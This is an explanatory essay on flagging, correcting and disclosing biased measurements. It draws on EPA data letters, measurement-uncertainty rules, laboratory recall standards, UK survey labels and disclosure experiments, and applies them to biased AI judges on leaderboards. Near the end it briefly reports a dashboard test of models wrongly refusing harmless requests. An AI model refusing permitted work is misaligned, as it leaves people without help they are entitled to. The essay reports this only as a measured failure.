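American environmental reviewers mark each measurement separately, because a laboratory that tests soil and water may report hundreds at once, some of them sound and some biased. Auditors usually give one opinion on a whole set of accounts, and statistical agencies tend to put one label on a whole publication and explain any particular problems in the text.

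### Letters for single measurements

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Superfund programme cleans up hazardous waste sites. Laboratories measure the pollutants, and a reviewer then checks the laboratories' quality-control tests and attaches a letter to any result those tests put in doubt. The EPA's *National Functional Guidelines for Inorganic Superfund Methods Data Review* (2020) defines the letters for metals and similar substances. The EPA still listed this edition in April 2026.

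| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Estimated: the number is approximate |
| J+ | Estimated, and may be too high |
| J− | Estimated, and may be too low |
| U | Not detected above the stated limit |
| UJ | Not detected, but the stated limit is itself approximate |
| R | Rejected: the substance may or may not be present |

A reader's conclusion can depend on the plus or minus sign. Suppose the legal limit for lead in a well is 30 micrograms per litre (µg/L) and the laboratory reports 36. If the result is marked "36 J−", the well is almost certainly over the limit, because the true figure is probably higher than 36. If it is marked "36 J+", the true figure is probably lower, so the well may be within the limit.

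Reviewers may add a plus or minus sign to the J only when there is an "overwhelming influence in one direction". They use a plain J for random error, or when one test suggests that a result is too high and another suggests that it is too low. For example, if a laboratory tests the same water twice and gets 90 and 120 µg/L, the results differ by 29% of their average. This exceeds the 20% limit, so both get a plain J, although nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

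### From a failed test to a letter

Take two invented wells. The laboratory can reliably measure lead down to 10 µg/L, and it finds 36 µg/L in Well 1 and none in Well 2. With the same batch it tests a control sample, which is clean water with 20 µg/L of added lead. The test gives a *recovery*:

recovery = amount found ÷ amount added × 100%

If the laboratory finds 11 of the 20 µg/L, its recovery is 55%. The guidelines accept 70% to 130% for most metals, so the laboratory should stop, fix the problem and test both wells again. If it doesn't, the reviewer assigns letters according to fixed limits:

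| Recovery of the control sample | Example | Well 1 (36 µg/L found) | Well 2 (none found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 35% | 36 J− | R |
| 40% to 69% | 55% | 36 J− | 10 UJ |
| 70% to 130% | 95% | 36 | 10 U |
| 131% to 150% | 135% | 36 J+ | 10 U |
| Above 150% | 160% | R | 10 U |

The same bias can make one result unreliable and leave another usable. At 35% recovery, the laboratory misses about two-thirds of the lead, so Well 2 could easily contain some even though none was detected. Well 1 certainly contains lead, probably more than the 36 µg/L measured. At 160% recovery, the laboratory measures more lead than is present, so the 36 µg/L is unreliable, but detecting none in Well 2 is good evidence that it is clean. Similarly, when an AI judge is lenient, its passes are doubtful, but the answers it fails are probably bad.

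To test for contamination, the laboratory takes clean water, called a blank, through the same steps as the samples. Suppose it finds 12 µg/L of lead in the blank. Any sample with at least ten times as much (120 µg/L) needs no letter, because contamination could account for only a small part of its lead. Well 1 has 36 µg/L, so the laboratory should prepare and test its water again. If it doesn't, under the guidelines the reviewer reports the blank's value, 12 µg/L, for the well and marks it J+ or R.

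The laboratory may not subtract 12 from 36. One blank shows how much lead got into one container, and the others could presumably have picked up more or less. But if the contamination really was 12 µg/L everywhere, the well contains 24 µg/L, and the substitute result, "12 J+", is half the true value yet is marked as possibly too high.

A third test checks whether something in the well water interferes with the measurement. The laboratory adds, say, 50 µg/L of lead to another portion of Well 1's water and measures 60 µg/L. It has recovered 60 − 36 = 24 of the added 50, or 48%, but the guidelines require at least 75%. It then adds lead to a portion it has already prepared for the instrument. If recovery is again below 75%, the reviewer marks Well 1's result J−. Otherwise the reviewer marks it only J, presumably because the two tests no longer agree on the direction of the bias. If the first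 recovery had been below 30%, the reviewer would still have kept a measured value, but would have rejected a finding of no lead if the second test also failed.

Where the guidelines offer two letters, the reviewer chooses based on how badly the test failed. The EPA's software instead assigns whichever letter better protects human health. It therefore uses J rather than R, because rejecting a measurement of lead, for example, would remove evidence of pollution. When the laboratory found nothing in a sample, R can be the safer choice. The guidelines let a reviewer use R instead of UJ when an important decision depends on the result, since someone might take a doubtful "not detected" to mean that the site is clean.

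These limits are defaults, and a project's own plan takes precedence. For soil, which is often uneven, the plan may widen the acceptable range for the third test to 10–150%. The reviewer has to record whose limits they used and describe the extent of each problem in a written narrative. The letters don't improve the measurements. ITRC's *Analytical Data Quality Review*, a guide from a coalition of US regulators, points out that checking data after the fact can't make poor data good.

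### How a biased number can still support a decision

The letters would be of little use if everyone ignored marked results. According to EPA's *Using Qualified Data to Document an Observed Release and Observed Contamination* (2022), people once treated all marked data as poor and left it out of the earliest site rankings. The fact sheet explains when staff may use marked data.

To establish that a site has released a pollutant that is also measurable in the surroundings, investigators must show that the concentration at the site is at least three times the background level and that the site is at least partly responsible. A bias that makes this test harder to pass does not undermine a positive finding. If the site's result is too low and the background result is too high, but the site's result is still at least three times the background, the true ratio is presumably even larger.

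A bias in the other direction calls for an *adjustment factor*, which the EPA bases on the range of recoveries that laboratories normally achieve for each substance:

| | Too low | Too high | Direction unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background result | Multiply by the factor | Use as it is | Multiply by the factor |
| Site result | Use as it is | Divide by the factor | Divide by the factor |

In one of the EPA's examples, water at a site contains 70 µg/L of trichloroethene, an industrial solvent, and the background level is 15 µg/L. The site's level is 4.7 times the background, but its result is marked as too high. Dividing it by 1.66, the factor for this solvent in water, gives about 42 µg/L. That is only 2.8 times the background, below the threshold of three, so the site fails the test. In another example, the soil results are 325 µg/kg at the site and 20 µg/kg for the background, and the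 direction of both biases is unknown. The least favourable assumption is that the site's result is too high and the background result too low. Adjusting both by a factor of 2.11 lowers the site's result to 154 and raises the background to 42. The ratio is still above three, so the site passes.

The EPA's factor moves a number to the unfavourable end of its plausible range. The agency says this is not a correction, because its quality-control data don't separate the sources of error and so can't be used to work out the true value. Staff use a factor of 10 for substances without a listed factor. They may choose a higher factor than the listed one but never a lower one, and they can't use rejected results. The EPA admits that the method is sometimes too cautious, but prefers it to throwing the data away. In 1996, a US appeals court accepted the agency's practice of judging defective data case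 by case, and held that it did not have to meet "a standard of absolute perfection".

This approach would also work for Alder and Birch, whose judge favours Alder by 6 percentage points, give or take 4. If Birch had won, a reader could accept the result knowing only the direction of the bias. Because Alder won, with 54%, a cautious evaluator would subtract 10 points, the top of that range. That leaves 44%, so the comparison can't show that Alder is better. It doesn't show that Birch is better either, because 44% is the worst case for Alder and not an estimate.

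### The rule that known errors should be corrected

Physicists and engineers follow a stricter rule. Under the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which several international scientific and standards bodies published in 1993 and reissued in 2008, they are expected to correct a result for every significant systematic effect they recognise. They must also include the uncertainty of the correction in the uncertainty of the result.

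Suppose a scale shows 500.0 grams, with a standard uncertainty of 0.4 grams from random error. A check against known weights shows that it reads 2.0 grams too high, and that figure has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 grams. If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

corrected result = 500.0 − 2.0 = 498.0 grams

uncertainty = √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 grams

The correction removed the known error but slightly increased the uncertainty. The correction formula for AI judges works on the same principle but often adds much more uncertainty. The guide allows people to omit a correction that is tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

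Some people leave the result uncorrected and widen the margin of error to cover the bias. The guide advises against this except in very special circumstances. For Alder's 54%, adding the 6 points of bias to the 3-point margin would give a range of 45% to 63%, most of which lies on the side that the evidence makes less likely. The corrected range was 43% to 53%. A reader given the wider range would still take 54% as the best estimate, and might not realise that the evaluator knew the direction of the judge's bias.

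The guide makes an exception when correcting each reading separately would be impractical. A thermometer might read 0.1 degrees too low when cold and 0.5 degrees too low when hot, with the error growing steadily in between. The guide suggests adding the average correction, 0.3 degrees, to every reading and including the variation around that average, here a standard uncertainty of about 0.12 degrees, with the other uncertainties. So even someone who can't correct each reading individually should remove the average bias. This works for a thermometer because its user knows the average error over the range. For several AI systems with different biases, adding the average correction to every score would leave the differences between those biases unchanged.

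The guide's rule and the EPA's ban on subtracting a blank seem to conflict because they assume different knowledge of the error. The scale's owner has measured the scale's error well enough to put an uncertainty on it. A laboratory with one contaminated blank knows that something is wrong but not how far off each sample is. An evaluator who has 500 human grades is closer to the scale's owner, and one who knows only that a judge belongs to the same family as Alder is closer to the laboratory.

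### What a laboratory must do about results it has already sent out

Many testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for their competence, last revised in 2017. It covers work that doesn't conform to the laboratory's own procedures or to what it agreed with the customer. Suppose that in June a laboratory discovers that one of its pipettes has been delivering 4% too little water since March, so that every result from it is 4% too low. The standard requires the laboratory to have a procedure for such cases, under which it must:

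1. Act according to levels of risk that it has set in advance. It may have to stop the work, repeat it or hold back reports.
2. Assess how serious the problem is, including its effect on earlier results.
3. Decide whether the affected work is acceptable.
4. Notify the customer and recall the work where necessary.
5. Have someone with the authority to do so approve the restart.

The laboratory must also keep records of all this. If the problem could happen again, the laboratory must deal with the cause, for instance by checking its pipettes more often.

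The second step matters most to past customers. One of them might have a March report of 29.5 µg/L of lead, just under a limit of 30. The correct figure is 29.5 ÷ 0.96, or 30.7, so the laboratory should tell that customer and withdraw the report. Another customer's 5.0 should have been 5.2, which probably changes nothing. By the same logic, an AI evaluator who found in June that a judge had favoured one company's models since March would recheck every ranking made since then, starting with the closest.

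When a laboratory issues a corrected report, it must identify what changed and, where appropriate, explain why. A complete replacement must refer to the original so that someone with both can tell which is valid. If a customer asks the laboratory to test a sample despite a known problem, such as a bottle that arrived warm, the report must state which results the problem may have affected.

The words "where necessary" leave the laboratory to judge how serious its own mistake was, and it has a commercial reason to decide that customers needn't know. The standard sets no percentage above which a laboratory must recall its results, and no deadline like the four business days that American companies have to withdraw their accounts. The main safeguard is that outside assessors, who decide whether the laboratory keeps its accreditation, can examine the records.

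### A survey that too few people answered

The UK's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks people whether they have a job or are looking for one. The survey's response rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*.

Fewer answers make the estimates noisier. They also make them biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Take 1,000 people in the labour force, of whom 50 are unemployed. If 12% of those with jobs answer and 16% of those without, the survey hears from 114 employed people and 8 unemployed ones. It puts unemployment at 6.6% instead of 5%. Statisticians give more weight to underrepresented groups, such as young men, but this can't remove the bias if unemployed young men are more willing to answer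 than employed ones. (The numbers are invented, and the real bias could go either way.)

The ONS had planned to publish new labour market figures on 17 October 2023. In *Partial rescheduling of UK labour market statistics publication*, it delayed some of the related data by a week and said falling response rates had complicated its work. It then withheld the survey estimates altogether. In a later notice, *Working and workless households in the UK*, it explained that the problem had worsened in the data collected for August.

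The government and the Bank of England still needed to know what was happening to jobs, so the ONS published a substitute and labelled it experimental. It extended the survey's figures from the period May to July 2023 onwards, using the growth rates of payroll tax data and of the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. In a hypothetical example, if the survey had last found 33.0 million people in work and payrolls then grew by 0.2%, the substitute would show about 33.07 million.

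Government records don't depend on survey responses, but they have gaps. Payroll data leave out the self-employed, and benefit records miss the many unemployed people who don't claim. Any error in the substitute series' starting point also carried through to later months. If the true figure in the summer was 33.3 million, the substitute series would be about 0.3 million too low every month, even if its growth rates were perfect.

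The ONS later extended the substitute to the countries and regions of the UK. An Institute for Employment Studies briefing, republished by SCTP (2024), reported that the ONS planned to bring back revised survey estimates in February 2024. The ONS did so as planned.

### The labels change

The ONS suspended the Labour Force Survey estimates' status as *accredited official statistics*, which marks figures that the regulator has found to meet its code of practice. The Scottish Government decided to remove the same status from its own monthly figures, which used the same survey. Humpherson, writing as head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, supported that decision in *Suspension of accredited official statistics status from Labour Force Survey-based estimates*. When the ONS resumed publishing its estimates, it called them "official statistics in development".

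The survey then recovered, partly because the ONS brought back face-to-face interviews and paid people more to take part. *ONS reports progress on labour force data collection* (Dojan, 2024) gives 42,398 individual responses for July to September 2024, up from 29,220 a year earlier. But the ONS warned that the figures would be unstable while the changes worked their way through the survey. *UK unemployment rate falls to 4.6% as vacancies drop 22,000 to 690,000* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that the dataset held 80,271 people by the same months of 2026, though the counts may not be exactly comparable. In April 2026, *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026) found the UK-wide estimates more precise, but the sample still too small for detailed regional figures.

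In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford wrote to the regulator on behalf of the ONS, in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, that the survey had improved enough to drop the words "in development" from its label. The estimates would become official statistics without accreditation, which the ONS would not seek to regain because it wanted to put its effort into a new survey. Humpherson replied that month, in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, by changing the accreditation from "suspended" to "cancelled", but said the change did not reflect concerns about the quality of the statistics.

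A reader who saw only the word "cancelled" would probably think the figures had got worse. The cancellation covers 20 sets of statistics across several departments, including figures on smoking, trade union membership and the Welsh language. It excludes regional household income because data from the affected surveys are only one of several inputs and do not dominate the result.

In October 2023, the ONS expected the new survey to supply headline figures from spring 2024. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) now sets a target of November 2027, if a full check that July shows that the survey is ready. Until then, the ONS is running both surveys, which it says harms the quality of both. Earlier in 2026, it had too few telephone interviewers for the old survey, and found that this had little effect on the main estimates but a small, noticeable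 effect on hours worked.

### A warning about one month's fall

The ONS's text can be much more informative than its labels. In November 2026, it reported that unemployment had fallen by 0.3 percentage points in a quarter, to 4.6%. The survey replaces about a fifth of its households every quarter. According to News Anyway, the ONS explained that the group that left had higher unemployment than the group that joined, which contributed to the fall. The new group also resembled other recent ones more closely, so the group that left was probably unusual.

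Suppose the survey has five groups of equal size. Four have 4.6% unemployment in both quarters. The fifth had 6.1% in the first quarter and is replaced by a group with 4.6%. The average falls from 4.9% to 4.6%, although nobody in the survey has found a job.

The ONS gave the direction of the effect, so readers know that unemployment probably fell by less than 0.3 points. The news reports don't estimate the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether the true fall was 0.2 points or nothing. Payroll data help a little. According to FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026), the number of employees on payrolls fell by 32,000 over the same quarter, which doesn't suggest a strong job market. But payrolls leave out the self-employed, so the two sources could disagree even if both were right.

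### One label or many, and who decides

The systems differ in what they mark, in how much they reveal about the bias, and in how they set their limits:

| System | What gets the mark or correction | Direction of bias | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA letters | Each measurement | Yes, when the evidence is strong | Fixed numbers, which a project can replace |
| Measurement guide | Each result | Yes, as part of the correction | "Significant" effects |
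| ISO/IEC 17025 | The affected work and its reports | Not required | Set by each laboratory |
| UK statistical labels | A whole set of statistics | No | Judgement of the agency and its regulator |
| Notes in the ONS's text | One estimate or one change | Sometimes | Judgement of the agency |

A label on a whole publication is easy to apply, but it doesn't separate the reliable figures from the unreliable ones. In April 2026, the UK's total employment figure and its regional details had the same status, although the sample supported the total much better. A letter on each measurement avoids this problem, as long as people copy the letter along with the number. The letter also gets lost when results are averaged. If a consultant averages a result of 36 J+ with nine unmarked results, someone has to decide whether the average needs a J+ too.

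The EPA's one-character signs show which conclusions are still safe, but not the size of the bias. A result of 36 J− can follow a recovery of 69% or of 10%. An auditor's qualified opinion normally gives the amount of a known error, but takes a paragraph to do it. A leaderboard with a thousand scores has room for a sign beside each one, but the evaluator would need evidence of the bias's direction, because some judges mark their own answers down rather than up.

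Fixed limits are harder to argue with than judgement. A laboratory that recovers 39% of the lead can't persuade a reviewer to mark its finding of no lead UJ instead of R, unless the project's plan set a different limit. But a recovery of 40% is hardly any better, and the default limits are the same whether the water is for drinking or for washing trucks. A person using judgement can take such things into account, but may also want a particular answer. It therefore matters that the EPA's reviewer does not work for the laboratory, whereas under ISO/IEC 17025 a laboratory decides for itself whether its own mistake was serious enough to report.

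## Do readers take account of a disclosed bias?

A warning about a biased judge helps only if readers change their conclusions because of it. Most of the research on whether they do is about biased human advisers and uncertain statistics, so applying it to AI scores takes some extrapolation.

### Advisers with a reason to exaggerate

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students work as advisers or estimators on six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote down a guess at its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, gives the full results.

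In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Estimators in only one of these two groups learned about this incentive, from a note in large bold type directly under the advice.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
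|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average distance between advice and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Average error of the estimate | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's average earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

When the advisers knew that estimators would see the note, they raised their advice by another $4.00. The estimators moved about $2.50 further from the advice, a difference that could be due to chance, and their errors grew by 30%.

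The estimates in the last column are very close to the jars' average value of $18.16, but some individual guesses were far too high and others far too low. Most people also underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the right answer. Estimators who ignored the advice had only their ten-second look to go on.

A second experiment in the thesis, with 261 people, avoided these problems. The estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh from a photo, a map and details such as the floor area. The advisers also knew each house's tax valuation and the prices of similar homes. Each estimator and adviser stayed paired for all four houses, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write the disclosure by hand.

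Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed one suggested $255,000. This time, disclosure clearly made the estimators more sceptical. They took $25,600 off the advice on average, compared with $11,200 without disclosure. But the advisers had inflated their advice by $51,600 over what they privately believed, compared with $31,400 without disclosure. The estimators therefore removed about half of the exaggeration with disclosure and about a third without it. Their earnings still fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, because the advice was so much worse.

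### Why both sides behaved this way

Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they hear. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

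The estimators knew from the note which way the adviser's incentive pointed, but they had to guess how much it had influenced this particular adviser. Cain adds that most people think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to lie, and so underestimate how much it can affect someone who is trying to be honest.

Estimators also had trouble ignoring a number once they had seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. In one test that Cain describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. People with higher sums gave later dates. Even professional estate agents changed their valuations of a house when researchers changed its asking price. In a mock trial, the judge told jurors that the lawyers' suggestions were not evidence. The jurors still awarded a median of $15 million when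 the plaintiff suggested between $15 million and $50 million, and $50 million when the plaintiff suggested between $50 million and $150 million.

Disclosing an AI judge's bias in a footnote doesn't make its grades worse, so the results for the estimators are more relevant to AI evaluation than those for the advisers. The people who run an evaluation could still react as the advisers did. A developer might be more willing to let its own model do the grading if a footnote seems to make this acceptable, but the coin and house experiments don't show whether that happens.

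### Telling people the direction

Cain and Moore also tested, in a small study that Cain's thesis describes briefly, whether people adjust more when they know the direction of a bias. They asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Before answering, each student saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted it too low. A third group read a vague warning that someone may have been trying to influence them "one way or another", and a fourth read that the figure was random.

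The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings had no significant effect. But this is weak evidence against naming the direction of a bias. There were two suggested figures and four warnings, so each of the eight combinations had only about 14 students. The researchers also seem to have assigned the warnings independently of the figures, so some students who saw a figure that was too low would have read that someone wanted them to answer too high.

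### When disclosure helped

Later experiments have more consistent results for readers than for advisers. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, lists one replication of the 2011 paper, by Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Sah again found that advisers gave more biased advice with disclosure, and found little or no sign that the people they advised discounted it more. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers expected little reaction to disclosure and did not consider deception more acceptable because of it.

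Robertson, a law professor, repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online. In Robertson (2010), *Biased Advice*, people saw small photographs of jars and received simulated advice, set at the averages from the original study. These are their average errors, measured against what unbiased advisers had thought the jars were worth:

| Advice | Average error |
|---|---|
| From an unbiased adviser | $3.56 |
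| From a biased adviser, not disclosed | $4.85 |
| From a biased adviser, disclosed | $6.49 |
| None | $9.76 |

The third group did worse than the second, but it also received worse advice, because Robertson copied the advisers' extra exaggeration. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading the note did harm. Putting the note before the advice instead of after it reduced the error by $0.24, too little to draw a conclusion from.

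Even the worst advice was much better than none, because people who saw only a photograph guessed badly. Robertson argues that disclosure is more likely to help when the adviser knows little more than the reader, because the reader then loses little by ignoring the advice. He also found that disclosure helped when people could consult an unbiased adviser too. For someone reading an AI leaderboard, the equivalent would be a second score from an unrelated judge.

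Disclosure can also make readers discount sound advice. Robertson concludes that disclosure may hurt people when an adviser has a conflict but gives unbiased advice anyway. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, point out that earlier studies often combined disclosure with poor advice, and ran six experiments with good advice. The same problem arises with AI judges, since some of them mark their own answers down. If Alder's judge did this, a reader who saw only "judge related to a system under test" would probably lower Alder's score when it should go up.

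Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. It is much harder to tell when an AI judge with a 6-point bias is wrong, because most of its verdicts are right.

Disclosure may do more good by changing the behavior of the person who has to disclose than by changing how readers respond. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money in which disclosure could be beneficial if advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. People who evaluate AI can often avoid it by choosing a different judge, and a disclosure requirement might lead them to do so. Competition may have a similar effect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar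 experiment a reputation to protect, and they suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Journal reviewers who saw the conflicts

Students guessing the value of coins are doing a very different task from specialists reading technical results. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a more comparable experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose reviewers normally don't see authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Between 2014 and 2018, the journal sent the statements to about half of its reviewers, chosen at random. The main analysis covers 888 manuscripts that had at least one reviewer with the statement and one without.

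Reviewers rated each manuscript from 1 to 5 for overall desirability:

| Manuscripts | With the statement | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| Authors reported a conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Authors reported no conflict | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

If reviewers had marked down the conflicted papers, the difference in the second row would be negative. In earlier research, the journal's editors typically said that it would take a difference of at least 0.4 points to change their decision, and all three intervals exclude an effect that large. The reviewers also rated seven specific aspects of each paper. Those who saw the statements gave slightly higher marks for whether the abstract accurately reflected the study, but with eight ratings in total, one such result could easily be chance.

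In a follow-up survey, 78% of the reviewers who had received a statement remembered it. Reviewers considered conflicts important and strongly believed that they could correct for them. But when John and colleagues asked reviewers what score they would have given in the other group, their answers were almost the same as their actual scores. Of 221 reviewers asked whether the statement had affected their written report, 81% answered "not at all".

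Reviewers may often have been right to leave the score alone. The journal's form counts a wide range of funding as a potential conflict. Of the 525 manuscripts with a potential conflict, 140 reported government funding and only 115 commercial funding. Reviewers mostly disagreed that these manuscripts' authors had significant conflicts. For the commercially funded papers, the two groups' average ratings were also nearly identical (2.88 and 2.85), but with so few papers, the trial could have missed a drop of up to about a quarter of a point.

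The journal also gave reviewers no advice on what to do about a conflict. They could reasonably have lowered the score, checked the methods more carefully or done nothing. A statement that the judge and Alder come from the same company leaves readers with the same problem. Reviewers could at least look for bias in the full manuscript, whereas someone reading a leaderboard usually has only a score.

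In most earlier studies, doctors who read short fictional abstracts rated research as less credible when the authors had a conflict of interest. John and colleagues suspect that such studies overestimate the effect, because the participants know they are being tested and know the "correct" answer. The effect may also not extend to doctors' actions. Robertson cites an experiment by Silverman and colleagues in which a disclosed conflict made no significant difference to how likely doctors were to prescribe a new drug. Medical journals still rely on disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reporting clinical trials, calls it important context for readers assessing the risk of bias.

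### Ranges, words and trust

Evaluators may worry that admitting a flaw will make readers distrust everything they publish. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty about statistics reduces trust. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperatures. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

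| Average rating, all topics | Number alone | Number and range | Number and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Adding a range to a number made people see it as less certain without clearly reducing their trust in it. Stating the uncertainty in words made the number seem much less certain and reduced trust in both the number and the writers. Across four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and also found that a range had at most a slight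 effect on trust in the number and none on trust in the source.

In the fourth experiment, on migration, van der Bles and colleagues checked whether people's politics affected the results. Those who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

People noticed a range but paid little attention to its width. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Few people know whether 142,000 is a wide range for an unemployment figure. Readers of an AI benchmark probably know even less about whether a ten-point interval is wide, unless they can compare it with the gap between two systems.

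In the third experiment, some people read that unemployment had fallen by "116,000" and others read the shortest warning, "an estimated 116,000". Both groups thought the figure was equally certain, though the full range was 17,000 to 215,000.

The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article. The article reported that unemployment had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. For some readers, it added that the true rate was between 3.7% and 4.1%. These readers saw the figure as slightly less certain but trusted it just as much. The researchers didn't ask them whether they still believed that unemployment had risen, although the range includes the old rate of 3.8%.

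These experiments are hard to apply to biased judges, mainly because they measured how people felt about a number, and an evaluator needs to know what people conclude from it. Lower trust may also be the right response if the number deserves less trust. In the experiments, the true value could be higher or lower than the reported number, whereas an evaluator who knows of a bias often knows that the score is probably too high.

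### What is known about readers of AI scores

Direct evidence about AI evaluation is scarce. A good experiment would show people the same leaderboard with and without a warning about the judge, then ask which system they would choose. We found no published experiment like this, though a wider search might find one.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It asked 21 people to explore a leaderboard of AI risks and rate their own understanding from 1 to 5. The average was 4.33 for knowing what a score represents and 4.62 for knowing whether higher is better. They were less sure that they could read the grades without relying on colour (3.90). The sample is very small, and people can feel they understand a score when they don't. The journal reviewers were also confident that they could correct for conflicts of interest.

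*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) summarises results in plain language on an "AI Nutrition Label", and keeps the definitions and the judges' verdicts in a more detailed view. The label is convenient for newcomers, but they won't see a warning that appears only in the detailed view. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, lists "User does not read disclaimers" among the things that could go wrong. The list also includes scores shown without their uncertainty, and an automatic grader that makes more mistakes on some systems than on others. The benchmark's designers expected these problems, but the list doesn't show how often they occur.

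*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) warns that people who read scores near the top of a benchmark without context may see important differences between models where there are none. That seems likely, but the paper analyses benchmarks, not how people interpret the scores.

Warnings can also disappear before readers see them. van der Bles and colleagues say that news reports normally give figures without any stated uncertainty. Journalists sometimes write "estimated", which made no clear difference to readers in the experiments, but they rarely print a range. Early reports on GPT-6 Astra also left out the difference in harnesses. The "at least" in METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview survived, presumably because it was part of the phrase that people quoted. These cases are too few to show how often caveats get lost.

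### A general caveat, a measured one, or a new headline

For Alder and Birch, the evaluator could warn readers in general terms, tell them the direction and size of the bias, or replace the headline figure with a corrected one. None of the experiments compares these three directly, so each row of the table is an extrapolation from other settings.

| What the evaluator writes | Relevant evidence | Where it comes from |
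|---|---|---|
| "Alder wins 54%. AI judges can be biased." | Readers often don't adjust. An explicit warning in words can reduce trust without showing how large the problem is. | Journal reviewers, student quizzes, news statistics |
| "Alder wins 54%. The judge favoured Alder by about 6 points." | People who know the direction of a bias may discount more, but too little. Stating its size should help, but these experiments didn't test that. | House prices, student quizzes |
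| "Alder wins 48% (43% to 53%)." | The first number people see has a strong influence, and readers of a range notice that there is uncertainty. | Anchoring experiments, news statistics |

The general caveat has the weakest support. Part of the evidence against it comes from the journal, the setting most like AI evaluation. Its reviewers were specialists assessing technical work, and knowing about a conflict of interest didn't change their scores.

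Readers who are told the size of the bias don't have to guess how much to subtract, unlike the house buyers. Some will still subtract too little. If they removed only half of the bias, as the estimators did with the house prices, they would lower Alder's 54% to 51% and conclude that Alder was ahead. Telling them that a bias of more than 4 points would reverse the result might prevent this, because they could compare the bias with 4 points instead of subtracting it.

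A corrected headline reaches people who never read the notes, even when someone copies only the number, but any mistake in the correction spreads just as widely. Readers also pay little attention to the width of a range, so some would take 48% to mean that Birch had won, although the interval includes 50%. "No clear winner" would be a safer headline for them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* takes a related approach with a test of how often a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. A model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe against cyber attacks, so the dashboard shows that test's results but leaves them out of the grade.

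## When should a result be corrected, qualified, flagged or rejected?

Researchers disagree about what to do with a biased judge. Some would ban any judge related to the systems under test, some would correct the judge's grades, some would publish everything and let readers decide, and some would withhold a result only if the bias could change its conclusion.

### Never let a model grade its own family

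Martinez (2026) recommends judging answers with a model from a different family than the model that wrote them, in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of research on how web pages get cited by AI search tools. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes testing models for particular applications, recommends the same for any test that compares companies.

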